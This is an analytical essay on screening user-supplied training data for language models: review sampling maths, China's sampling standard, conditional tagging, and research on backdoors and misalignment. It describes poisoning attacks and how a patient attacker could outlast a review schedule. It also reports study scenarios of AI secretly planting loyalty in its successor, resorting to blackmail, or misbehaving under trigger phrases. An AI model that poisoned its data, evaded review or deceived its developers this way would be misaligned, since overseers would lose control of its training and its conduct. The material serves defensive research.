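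A new service may have little data to spare. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code completion model at Tencent, a Chinese technology company, on the code that users finally left in their files after correcting or ignoring the model's suggestions. In a test on Python code, performance improved as they increased the training data from 30,000 examples to 200,000, so withholding good data can limit a model's performance. But their main model used only 50,000 carefully filtered examples, from a service whose 10,000 or so daily users made about 2.7 million requests a day. At that scale, strict filtering still leaves plenty to train on, though a service with 100 users would find it harder to filter strictly and still have enough data.

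Finally, early users may not resemble later ones, so lessons from the first weeks may not last. The evidence is mixed. Dong and colleagues trained on data from developers inside Tencent Cloud, where the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. Among outside users, the rate was 25.0% with the old model and 37.6% with the new one. The early users were a good guide to the later ones, but both groups were programmers doing the same kind of work, and they had reason to correct bad code because they would have to use it.

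Tay is a counterexample. Microsoft had been encouraged by XiaoIce, its chatbot in China, which had about 40 million users. Vanian suggests that XiaoIce stayed polite partly because it learned from a heavily censored internet. Microsoft's experience with XiaoIce and its user studies did not prepare it for Twitter. Early users seem to be a better guide to what honest people want than to how hostile people will behave.

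### The closest thing to a comparison

No published study seems to have varied how closely users' data is reviewed in otherwise identical systems and compared the resulting models. The three cases cannot substitute for such a study because they differ in almost everything else.

The nearest evidence comes from Wikipedia, where some language editions use FlaggedRevs to hide edits by newcomers and people without accounts until a trusted volunteer approves them. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 editions over the 12 months before and after they introduced FlaggedRevs.

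The number of bad edits that readers could see fell sharply for editors without accounts and for first-time registered editors, by almost 1.8 standard deviations (a measure of how widely an edition's monthly figures vary). It showed no statistically clear change for registered editors who had contributed before, many of whom were exempt from review. The researchers found some evidence that the system discouraged people without accounts, but its effects on the number and quality of contributions were moderate at most.

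The drop in visible bad edits is unsurprising, since the system hides edits until someone approves them. The small side effects are more informative because they suggest that developers may overestimate how many good contributors strict review would drive away, especially as chatbot users do not normally see whether their conversations enter training. But the study had no randomly chosen control group of editions. It also compared review before publication with review afterwards, so it does not show whether a developer should read 1% of the data or 10%.

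The system also created work for reviewers and staff. It sent past edits by untrusted users to the reviewers, who rejected many of them in the first month. A developer who introduces review late could face a similar backlog. In April 2017, Wikipedia's operators stopped installing the system on more editions because of technical problems and the staff time needed to configure and maintain it.

### How many examples to read

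Although experiments don't show what level of review works best, probability gives a minimum. If a share p of the data is bad, the chance that n randomly chosen items include no bad ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, that has to be 5% or less, so

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

rounded up.

| Share of bad items | Items to read | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 30 minutes |
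| 1% | 299 | 2.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 25 hours |
| 250 in a million | 11,982 | 100 hours |

The sample size depends on how rare the bad items are and hardly at all on the size of the dataset. A developer with 100 million items, of which 0.1% are bad, still needs to read only 2,995.

However, a reviewer may read a poisoned item without recognising it. A sample of 11,982 items would contain about three poisoned ones on average. If they were polite cooking answers that recommended the same pan, a reviewer might read them days apart without connecting them. If reviewers recognise only a share q of the bad items they read, p × q replaces p in the formula, and if q is zero, reading more doesn't help. With 250 bad items in a million and a reviewer who recognises one in five, the sample grows to 59,914 items, or about 500 hours of reading.

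The sample also has to be random, because items that users report or a classifier flags can't show how many bad ones the classifier missed.

### China's sampling rules

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), gives specific numbers for sampling. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and is aimed mainly at generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published an English translation in 2026.

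The main rules concern "illegal and unhealthy" information, which covers 29 kinds of risk, including pornography, ethnic hatred, invasions of privacy and content that harms the national image. Chinese providers therefore have to screen for political content as well as abuse.

| Stage | What the provider or assessor checks | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before collecting from a source | A random sample | No collection if more than 5% is illegal or unhealthy |
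| After collecting from a source | Another random sample | No training on that source if more than 5% is illegal or unhealthy |
| Assessing training data by hand | At least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% must pass |
| Assessing training data by software | At least 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% must pass |
| Checking consent for users' data | At least 10% of the data or 1,000 items | Every item needs a record of the user's authorisation |

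The 5% limits are in the main text, while the sample sizes and pass marks in the last three rows come from an appendix of assessment methods marked "for reference". Providers must also filter all training data, regardless of the sample results. Users must be able to turn off training on what they type, for example within four clicks of the main screen. The translators doubt that the stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

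A sample of 4,000 is large enough to measure general quality. If 5% of a dataset were bad, it would pass the 96% test only about once in 500 attempts. But the test would not stop a small poisoning attack. With 250 poisoned items in a million, a sample of 4,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one, but the dataset can still pass with up to 160 bad items in the sample. The standard separately requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, but it sets no numerical threshold for those inspections.

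The 5% limit could be severe for chat data. If a provider treated all of a chatbot's users as one source, and 7.1% of their messages were unhealthy, as in ToxicChat, it could not train on any of their messages, including the other 93%. The standard's examples of a source are a domain name, a data provider and an open dataset, so it is unclear whether a service's users count as one source or many.

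### A rule for reducing review

A developer could reduce review according to what reviewers find, with no fixed timetable. Suppose 100,000 contributions a week pass the automatic filters. Reviewers start by reading a random 12% of them. Each time they read 2,995 items in a row without finding a bad one, the developer halves the share, but never takes it below 1%. After k clean runs, the share is

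max(1%, 12% / 2ᵏ)

If reviewers find a poisoned example, or the developer adds a new data source or reward, the share goes back to 12% and the count starts again.

| Share read | Items a week | Reading time a week | Time needed for a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 12,000 | 100 hours | 1.7 days |
| 6% | 6,000 | 50 hours | 3.5 days |
| 3% | 3,000 | 25 hours | 7 days |
| 1.5% | 1,500 | 12.5 hours | 14 days |
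| 1% | 1,000 | 8 hours | Permanent |

Review falls to its permanent level after about 26 days at the earliest. If 0.1% of the data is bad and reviewers recognise every bad item they see, each run has only a 5% chance of finding none. If poisoned items make up 250 in a million, a single run has a 47% chance of missing them, but the four runs together cover 11,980 items and have only about a 5% chance of missing them.

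Training on each week's data should wait until reviewers have finished that week's sample, so that they can stop a bad batch. Cursor could not wait this long without giving up its five-hour cycle, so it would have to rely more on automatic checks and on testing each version.

The limit of 0.1% suits poison better than abuse. If 7.1% of raw messages are toxic and the filter catches 80% of them, about 1.5% of what passes will still be toxic. That is well above the limit, so the share read would stay at 12% indefinitely. A developer who can tolerate some abuse in the training data could set a separate limit for it, such as 1%, which would need clean runs of only 299 items.

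### How a patient attacker would test the rule

An attacker could contribute good data for 26 days, wait for review to fall to 1%, and then start sending poisoned data. This would work on German Wikipedia, because editors automatically become trusted after 300 edits with at least 30 comments, and their later edits skip review. The rule above draws the permanent sample without regard to contributors' records, so a good reputation doesn't exempt anyone's data from it.

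If m poisoned examples pass the filters and reviewers read a share f, the chance that they draw at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

The table compares a permanent share of 1% with one of 6%, both for 250 poisoned examples and for the 50 that Furukawa and Oprea used to make a model leak data.

| Poisoned examples | Share read | Chance of drawing at least one | Chance of recognising at least one, if reviewers recognise one in five |
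|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1% | 92% | 39% |
| 250 | 6% | Over 99.9% | 95% |
| 50 | 1% | 39% | 10% |
| 50 | 6% | 95% | 45% |

A permanent 1% sample therefore protects reasonably well against 250 fairly obvious examples but poorly against 50 subtle ones. Raising the sample to 6% would take 50 hours of reading a week for as long as the service ran.

These odds depend only on how many poisoned examples there are and what share people read, so sending the examples slowly doesn't change them. It does give the attacker more time before being detected. With a 1% sample, an average of 99 poisoned examples get through before reviewers draw the first. If the attacker sends a few each week, most of those will already be in a released model by then, and the developer would need records and saved versions to roll it back.

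The permanent sample has to be a fixed percentage of the data rather than a fixed number of items. If the service grew to a million contributions a week and reviewers still read 1,000, they would see only 0.1% of the data, and their chance of drawing at least one of 250 poisoned examples would fall from 92% to 22%.

An attacker could also exploit this rule by sending one crude poisoned example every few weeks. This would keep pushing review back to 12%, at 100 hours a week, until the developer ran out of money or began to ignore the alarms. To limit this, the developer could raise the share reviewed only for the subject or group of accounts involved, and keep the random 1% sample for everything else.

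Software can check all of the data for some attacks without anyone reading it, so the developer doesn't have to reduce those checks over time. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends recording how fast each source submits feedback and comparing the pattern of ratings with a baseline. A typical warning sign would be a 400% jump in five-star ratings for one tool, all from a single region or range of internet addresses.

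A patient attacker would avoid sudden jumps. Banerjee and Aarne warn that people could gradually shift a model's behaviour through the feedback its developer trains on, without breaking into the developer's systems. If fake accounts raised the number of favourable ratings for one product by 1% a week, a comparison with the previous week would show almost nothing, but after a year the number would be 68% higher. The developer should also compare current ratings with those from launch. Genuine changes in users' tastes would trigger that check too, so someone would have to read a sample of the ratings behind any large drift.

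## Tagging data as good or bad instead of deleting it

Deleting everything a filter flags also removes good examples flagged by mistake and any useful facts in the bad ones. Conditional training keeps both. The developer tags text as good or bad, trains the model on all of it, and then asks the model for good text. Most experiments with this method concern pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a vast body of text. Their results apply only partly to users' conversations, which developers usually add later.

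### How the tags work

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used a simple version with four steps:

1. Software splits each document into segments, which are sentences of prose or lines of code, and a classifier scores each one.
2. If a segment's score reaches a threshold, the software puts a good tag in front of it. Otherwise it puts a bad tag there. The model treats each tag as a single new word.
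3. The model trains on all the text by predicting each next token, as in ordinary pretraining.
4. When people use the model, its output starts from a good tag, and the software sets the probability of the bad tag to zero so that the model can't switch.

If xᵢ is segment i and cᵢ is its tag, training maximises

log p(x₁ | c₁) + log p(x₂ | c₁, x₁, c₂) + log p(x₃ | c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, c₃) + …

The training is ordinary next-token prediction, except that the model also gets the tag as input. Korbak and colleagues trained the model to predict the tags too, so it learned to estimate whether the next sentence was likely to be bad.

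A model without tags mixes the two kinds of text. The probability it gives to a continuation y is roughly

p(y | context) = p(good | context) × p(y | context, good) + p(bad | context) × p(y | context, bad)

Suppose 5% of the replies at some point in an online argument are insults, and every insult carries the bad tag. An ordinary model gives insults a probability of about 5%. A model trained with tags gives them a high probability after a bad tag and almost none after a good one, so starting from the good tag removes nearly all of them. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar equation to explain why ordinary models are easy to manipulate. An ordinary model has to infer from the context what kind of text it is continuing, so whoever writes the context can influence the result.

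The model can still learn facts from text tagged as bad because it uses the same parameters to predict good and bad text. For example, an abusive post about a volcano may give the correct date of its last eruption. The bad tag helps the model predict the abuse but not the date, so training tends to link the abuse to the tag and leave the date available under either tag. This separation isn't guaranteed to be complete, so experiments are needed to test it.

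### The founding experiment

Korbak and colleagues trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens each. The three tasks were to avoid toxic language, to avoid personal data such as names and email addresses, and to write Python code that follows the language's official style guide. Under the strict thresholds they used, a sentence got the bad tag if the classifier gave it more than about a 0.06% chance of being toxic, or if the detector found any personal data in it.

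They compared five ways of using the scores with ordinary pretraining.

| Method | What it does with bad text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional training | Tags it and trains on it | No other method beat it on both behaviour and general ability in any task |
| Filtering | Deletes documents with low average scores and repeats the rest | Best or second best at avoiding bad output, but the largest loss of ability in two tasks |
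| Unlikelihood training | Trains the model to make its words less probable | Large improvement on toxicity, slight on the other tasks |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives it less weight | Slight improvement, with a significant loss of ability |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Weights it by how its score compares with what the model expected | Much the same as reward-weighted regression |

With conditional training, the average toxicity of the models' output fell almost 13-fold, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Models trained this way were slightly better than ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage, which fits the idea that they had learned from the bad text too. They were worse at solving programming problems. Only filtering matched ordinary pretraining on those problems, and only on one of two measures.

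The researchers also had another language model write prompts designed to provoke bad output, building on the most successful ones over ten rounds. On toxicity and personal data, ordinary models' responses were still up to ten times worse than the tagged models' responses. But the tagged models' responses got worse with each round and showed no sign of levelling off.

The experiment used the same classifiers to tag the data and score the results, which is one weakness. If the toxicity classifier missed a kind of abuse, the model could have learned it under the good tag, and the evaluation would have missed it too.

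Korbak and colleagues then tested whether a developer could pretrain a model in the ordinary way and add the feedback later. They switched to training with feedback for either the last half or the last tenth of the data. The models produced 0.0013 detected items of personal data per character with tags throughout, 0.0018 with feedback in the last half, and 0.0023 with feedback in the last tenth. The model with tags throughout took ten rounds of attack to become as bad as a fine-tuned model was after the first.

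This makes tagging less promising for users' data, which mostly arrives during fine-tuning. Adding new tags to a finished model also made it noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens of training, and many fine-tuning datasets are smaller than that. A developer who wants to tag users' contributions would do better to teach the model the tags during pretraining. Google put such tags in part of the pretraining data for PaLM 2, its 2023 language model.

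### Dearnaley's proposal

In 2023, Roger Dearnaley, a machine learning engineer, responded to Korbak and colleagues' results by proposing a more ambitious plan, with separate opening and closing tags for passages involving deceit, power-seeking, criminality and other behaviours. A developer could then block the opening deceit tag during generation, so that the model never starts a passage it would tag as deceitful. The developer could also record the tag's probability before blocking it. A sudden rise would be a sign that the model was close to deceiving someone, perhaps because a user was attempting a jailbreak.

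Whether a model may use other tags would depend on the service. A customer service bot might never write a passage tagged as angry, while a novelist's assistant could do so freely.

Tagging is appealing partly because the classifier only has to recognise deceit in text that people have already written. If a developer penalises a model whenever a classifier flags its output, the model may learn to fool the classifier. People who wrote old web pages weren't trying to fool one. That advantage is weaker for user-provided data, because contributors can change what they write to get the good tag.

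Several people who replied were enthusiastic. One thought the approach would improve with scale, because more training should teach a model finer distinctions between the tags. Others worried that it would leave a simple switch for bad behaviour inside the model, which a bug or a leak of the model's parameters could expose. Dearnaley agreed that releasing the parameters of a model with a criminality tag would be unwise, and suggested training a copy with the tag permanently off, though that copy would be bad at writing crime fiction.

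Another reply argued that a model unable to produce bad passages couldn't warn anyone about a danger. Dearnaley answered that the tags should mark deceit, not discussion of it, so a truthful statement that someone else is lying would carry no deceit tag. This distinction is hard for a classifier to make, as HarmFormer's false alarms on reports of hatred showed.

Nobody in the discussion had tried this method. When someone asked why it was better than classifying the model's output and penalising deceit, Dearnaley admitted that the case for it was largely intuitive and that it needed testing.

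### Safety Pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested a related use of tags, together with three kinds of rewritten data, on models with 1.7 billion parameters. Two classifiers scored each web page from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and the researchers used the higher score in order to miss fewer harmful pages. They then made four changes:

- **Rewriting.** A language model turned pages scored 1 to 3 into lessons, podcast scripts, conversations and similar formats that kept the information and explained why it was sensitive. For example, a page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.
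- **Refusals.** For pages scored 4 or 5, it wrote dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely refuses and explains why.
- **Moral education.** It turned those dialogues into articles about the ethical principle involved.
- **Tags.** The researchers inserted a warning tag at random positions in unsafe text, amounting to 5% of its length. Safe text got no tag.

The warning tag worked more like Dearnaley's warning light than like Korbak and colleagues' good tag. In a procedure the researchers call SafeBeam, the model generated several possible continuations at once. At each step, the software discarded the half most likely to be followed by the warning tag, then kept the most probable of the rest.

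To test how well the safety training lasted, they fine-tuned each model on harmless math problems, then measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% | |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | −8.5 |
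| Moral education added | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| Tags and SafeBeam added | 8.4% | −11.6 |

Deleting all the unsafe training data made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. They write that moral education brought the largest gain, but in their figures it brought the smallest gain of the three kinds of rewritten data. They also added each change on top of the earlier ones, so the gain from each might have been different in another order.

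The tags seem to have helped most, but the last row reflects both tagging the data and choosing the output with SafeBeam. SafeBeam needs the tag to work, so the figures don't show how much the tags would help a model that generates text in the ordinary way.

General ability hardly changed. The average score on nine standard tests was 42.8% with unfiltered text and 42.9% with all three kinds of rewritten data, though the score on mathematics problems fell from 7.0% to 4.7%. The paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests, but its results section reports no apparent increase.

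### Tests in 2026

*Safety Pretraining* applied its changes from the start. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same data and model size but introduced the changes after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, with only safe text before that. With SafeBeam, models were generally safest when the tags were there from the start, but they resisted automatically optimised jailbreaks better when the tags were added later. With ordinary generation, models tended to do better when they were trained on safe text first and the changes were introduced later.

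A label can also contain more than a good or bad rating. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* inserted short reflections on values into flagged documents in the pretraining data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. These models resisted jailbreaks better than models trained on the unaltered text or on text with the harmful documents filtered out. Including reflections throughout pretraining, rather than only near the end, raised scores on a test of moral dilemmas by about 4 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters and 19 at 3 billion. The larger model also trained on five times as much text, so size alone may not explain the difference.

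The largest test, reported in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), used models with 30 billion, 120 billion and 550 billion parameters. The researchers taught finished base models a new quarantine tag, rather than tagging ordinary pretraining data. They trained the models on about 300 million tokens of invented documents describing AI systems that misbehave in quarantine mode, for research purposes, and behave well outside it. They then fine-tuned the models on about 18,000 examples of risky medical, financial and sporting advice, with an instruction that placed the model in quarantine mode. This resembles the problem of users' data because the harmful examples arrive late in training and the developer wants the model to learn something else from them.

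Without the tag, the 120-billion-parameter model misbehaved on 21% of questions like those in the risky data, compared with 49% for a model that had the same instructions but had never read the invented documents. On six broader tests of misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. The first model still picked up harmless features of the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German.

The method was much less reliable at other model sizes. It did not work consistently on the 30-billion-parameter model, and it reduced the broader misbehaviour of the 550-billion-parameter model but barely changed its risky advice. O'Brien and colleagues had tuned their settings for the middle size. Using more documents didn't always help. The model misbehaved more with 1.8 billion tokens of them than with 300 million, possibly because it retained the bad behaviour better than the condition attached to it.

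In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the harmful examples that asks for the bad behaviour, so the model is less likely to learn that behaviour as normal. This takes far fewer resources than the quarantine tag. In this experiment, it reduced risky advice more than the tag did and was about as good on the broader tests. A developer who only needs to tag fine-tuning data may therefore not need a special symbol.

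### What the tags would do to users' data

Suppose a service has 100,000 contributions, 5% of them bad, and a tagger that catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Tagged good | Tagged bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad contributions | 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| Good contributions | 90,250 | 4,750 | 95,000 |
| Total | 90,750 | 9,250 | 100,000 |

Of the data with the good tag, 500 out of 90,750, or about 0.55%, is still bad. If b is the share of all data that is bad, r is the tagger's recall and f is its false positive rate, the general formula is

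b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

Deleting the flagged data would leave the same share of bad data, 0.55%, in what remained, but tagging keeps the 4,750 good contributions that the tagger flagged by mistake. These make up just over half of the data tagged bad, so the bad tag is much less reliable than the good one.

Because false alarms do less harm with tagging than with deletion, the developer can use a stricter tagger. If a lower threshold raised recall to 99% and the false positive rate to 20%, only 0.07% of the good-tagged data would be bad. A deletion filter with those settings would throw away 19,000 good contributions. Tagging would keep them, but the model would learn to associate their style with bad text, which could be a separate problem if many came from one dialect or community.

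In conversations, the developer should tag each message separately. If a user insults a chatbot and it answers calmly, tagging the whole conversation as bad would also mark the calm answer as bad. Korbak and colleagues found that tags worked substantially better on segments than on whole documents.

The figure of 0.55% is misleadingly low for poison, because a poisoner writes examples specifically to earn the good tag. Unlike scattered insults, these examples can all train the model toward the same behavior. Suppose 250 of the 500 missed contributions are the cooking answers with the planted pan recommendation. The share of bad data is still 0.55%, but if only 10 honest answers with the good tag mention the trigger town, then 96% of the good-tagged answers that mention it recommend the pan.

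The model would therefore learn the backdoor as part of good behaviour, so starting from the good tag wouldn't suppress it. As with other backdoors, adding more honest data wouldn't help much.

The problem is even worse if users' ratings decide the tags, because a poisoner could then get false answers tagged as good and true ones as bad without having to fool a classifier. Developers should also remove any text in a contribution that imitates a tag, so that contributors can't write their own tags.

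When a developer finds poisoned examples, deleting them is safer than tagging them as bad. A model may learn a useful fact from an abusive post, but it would learn little from a planted recommendation for a pan. Keeping the recommendation would also mean relying on the bad tag to contain the backdoor, and the evidence that tags can do this is poor.

### Whether the bad behaviour stays behind its tag

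A model trained this way has learned to produce bad text on request, and anyone who can set the tag can request it. Rallio (2023) demonstrated this in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, using early open models from LAION, a group that builds open AI datasets. The same model acted as a helpful chatbot or a very unhelpful one, depending on the descriptive tags in front of the text. A company can prevent users from setting the tags if it runs the model on its own servers, but not once it releases the parameters.

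Users may be able to trigger misbehaviour without the tag. When O'Brien and colleagues told their fine-tuned model in ordinary words that it was in "quarantine mode", without using the special symbol, its rate of misbehaviour on questions similar to the risky training data rose from 21% to 51%. The words "sandbox" and "simulation" also raised the rate. The same words had no effect before the model was fine-tuned on risky advice.

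Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found similar leaks after inoculation prompting in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). They trained GPT-4.1 on data that made it take on the character of Adolf Hitler when a question used a certain format, and added an instruction to the training data to adopt unexpected characters. Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without an instruction, but almost always did when given the training instruction. Some also did when told never to adopt unexpected characters, apparently because the wording was similar.

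The same problem can occur with untagged data, because a model can treat an ordinary topic as a tag. In another of their experiments, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes for other food. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

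These leaks matter more for dangerous knowledge than for rudeness. If a model should not be able to do something at all, deleting the data is easier to justify than tagging it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from pretraining as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They deleted individual tokens instead of whole documents, which preserved more useful knowledge. Filtering reduced their largest models' medical ability as much as training with about 7,000 times less computing power would have.

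### One tag for different wrongs

A single scale treats very different texts alike. In *Safety Pretraining*, a page can score 4 for strong profanity, for describing a conspiracy theory or for encouraging self-harm, and all of these pages get the same warning tag. A developer can't use that tag to allow swearing in fiction while blocking encouragement of self-harm.

The separate tags Dearnaley proposed would solve this, but the developer would have to choose the categories before pretraining. Castillo and colleagues tried to avoid that choice by using many descriptive features. They started with 65,536 features that another language model uses internally to represent text, removed the unclear ones, and grouped the rest into 844. For each passage, their 3-billion-parameter model receives a list of some features that are present and some that are absent. The list comes through a separate channel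 that the text can't alter.

In their tests, this steered the model more strongly than written instructions steered comparable open models, and it held up better against prompts designed to undo the steering. Their attackers controlled only the text, so the results don't show what happens if someone gains access to the channel. Someone still has to decide which of the 844 features are undesirable.

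One advantage of a broad tag is that it may cover misbehaviour the developer didn't foresee. Some of O'Brien and colleagues' models were trained on documents that covered only AI systems that deceive or seek to preserve themselves, with nothing about risky advice. These models still gave less risky advice outside quarantine mode after the later fine-tuning. When the researchers used reinforcement learning that rewarded risky advice, only the documents that mixed several kinds of misbehaviour worked in every run.

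### What later training does to the tags

Tags stop offering protection if later training weakens their link to the text they mark. The most direct evidence comes from Maini and colleagues, who tested models after fine-tuning them on mathematics. About 8% of harmful requests succeeded against the model that had seen tags throughout pretraining, compared with about 30% against the model that had first seen them during instruction training, before the mathematics fine-tuning. Tags learned early therefore seem to last better, which agrees with Korbak and colleagues' results on much smaller models.

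Maini and colleagues also included some tagged examples in the instruction training to reinforce what the tag meant. A developer who pretrains with tags and then fine-tunes on untagged user data would skip that step and might get less protection.

Later training can also leave bad behaviour in place while making it harder to find. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misbehave outside coding too. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of good conduct, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions. When they added an instruction that resembled the coding tasks, the rate of misaligned answers was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%. A developer therefore has to test the model with cues that resemble the bad data as well as with ordinary questions.

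Maini et al. and Sam et al. each tested the effect of one round of harmless fine-tuning. Neither team tested fine-tuning meant to break the tags, or the dozens of rounds a service would run if it retrained on its users' data every few hours. Such a service would have to include tagged examples in each round and check regularly that the good tag still worked.

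## Removing bad data, adding good data, and who decides which is which

Developers can delete or tag text that people have already supplied, and they can also add new text that shows good conduct. The added text could affect choices unrelated to offensive language, such as whether a model deceives the people it works for.

### Stories about good and bad AI

Language models learn about AI from what people write about it, including safety research and science fiction. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether these descriptions influence how a model acts when told it is an AI.

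The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they used a keyword list to remove almost everything about AI, good or bad, which was about 9% of the text. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, such as news articles and film plots, which made up about 1% of the total. One of these models was given documents about AI systems that behaved well when the stakes were high, and the other was given documents about AI systems that behaved badly.

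The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good option and a bad one. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The misalignment score is how often a model picks the bad option, so random guessing would score 50%. The invented documents covered situations like those in the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and podcasts. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

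The researchers then gave all four models the same later training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference training. About 300,000 of the conversations came from WildChat. The last column shows the scores after this training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after later training |
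|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Almost all removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad conduct added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good conduct added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding text about good conduct worked much better than removing text about AI, and it also helped on the textbook questions. Doing both lowered the score on the article questions only a little further, to 4% before later training. The keyword list removed useful discussion, such as a news report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI.

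Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about bad conduct ended up with a better score than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. But timing mattered, and when they added such documents only in the last 1% of pretraining, the score after later training was 43%. This result is more relevant to user data, which also usually arrives late.

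Pretraining on text about good conduct did not protect the models from bad data in fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned all four on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Every model began to misbehave more widely, and none consistently resisted better than the others. Developers who add good text therefore still have to screen the data users supply.

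The added text lowered the average score on seven tests of ability from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The benefit may also be smaller than the drop from 45% to 9% suggests, because 45% is close to the score from guessing. OLMo 2, a model of similar size that was not trained on the invented documents, scored 8% after its own later training.

### The same documents in a stronger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of these documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither set. All three were then trained to reason through problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

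On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the copy trained on documents about good conduct did best and the copy trained on documents about bad conduct did worst, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study. On most conversational tests, those two copies did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither set. The two exceptions were that the good documents led to less blackmail in a fictional scenario, and the bad ones led to better answers on a test about concern for human well-being. When the models acted as agents, for example on impossible coding tasks that created an incentive to cheat, their average scores did not differ significantly.

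OpenAI suggests that training a model on the subject at all may matter more than whether the AI in the story chooses well. Its test used far fewer documents than the original study and added them only after pretraining, so using more documents or adding them earlier might still work. But its conversation and agent tests are closer to real use than two-option questions. For now, the fall from 45% to 9% is good evidence of how a small model answers questions like those in its training documents, but weak evidence of what a chatbot would do for its users.

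### Why a model may need to read about wrongdoing

One objection to removing bad text is that a model needs some knowledge of wrongdoing to recognise and correct it. A model that had never read about cheating might still find a way to cheat during later training, and would be less able to tell that its developers didn't want it to.

Tice and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results. In many of their documents about good conduct, an AI considers a harmful action and decides against it. The training data of the model trained without text about AI contained almost no examples of such decisions. This explanation also fits Maini and colleagues' finding that deleting unsafe pages made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

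In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues tested the idea on abusive language. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of each version's data. They trained each version twice to reduce the effect of chance.

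Their reasoning starts from how models store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. The researchers measure a concept's entanglement as

E = the largest value of |v · w|

where v is the concept's direction, w is the direction of any other concept, and both have a length of 1. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech. If a developer pushes the model's internal activity 10 units away from toxicity, it also moves 8 units away from informal speech. If the entanglement were 0.2, it would move only 2. In a tiny artificial model, entanglement fell sharply for a rare pattern when the researchers supplied more examples of it.

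OLMo-1B showed signs of the same effect. Simple classifiers using the model's internal activity were slightly better at recognising toxic text when the model had trained on 4chan posts. This suggested that toxicity would also be easier to suppress.

To test that, they tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic. One was steering, which pushes the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text. The table shows the average toxicity of the models' output, scored from 0 to 100 by Perspective API. ToxiGen contains statements about minority groups, and RealToxicityPrompts contains unfinished sentences likely to prompt abusive completions.

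| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 50 | 31 | 46 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32 | 29 | 31 | 25 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39 | 38 | 28 | 26 |
| DPO | 39 | 27 | 30 | 13 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 16 | 25 | 20 |
| Strong steering | 20 | 3 | 13 | 7 |

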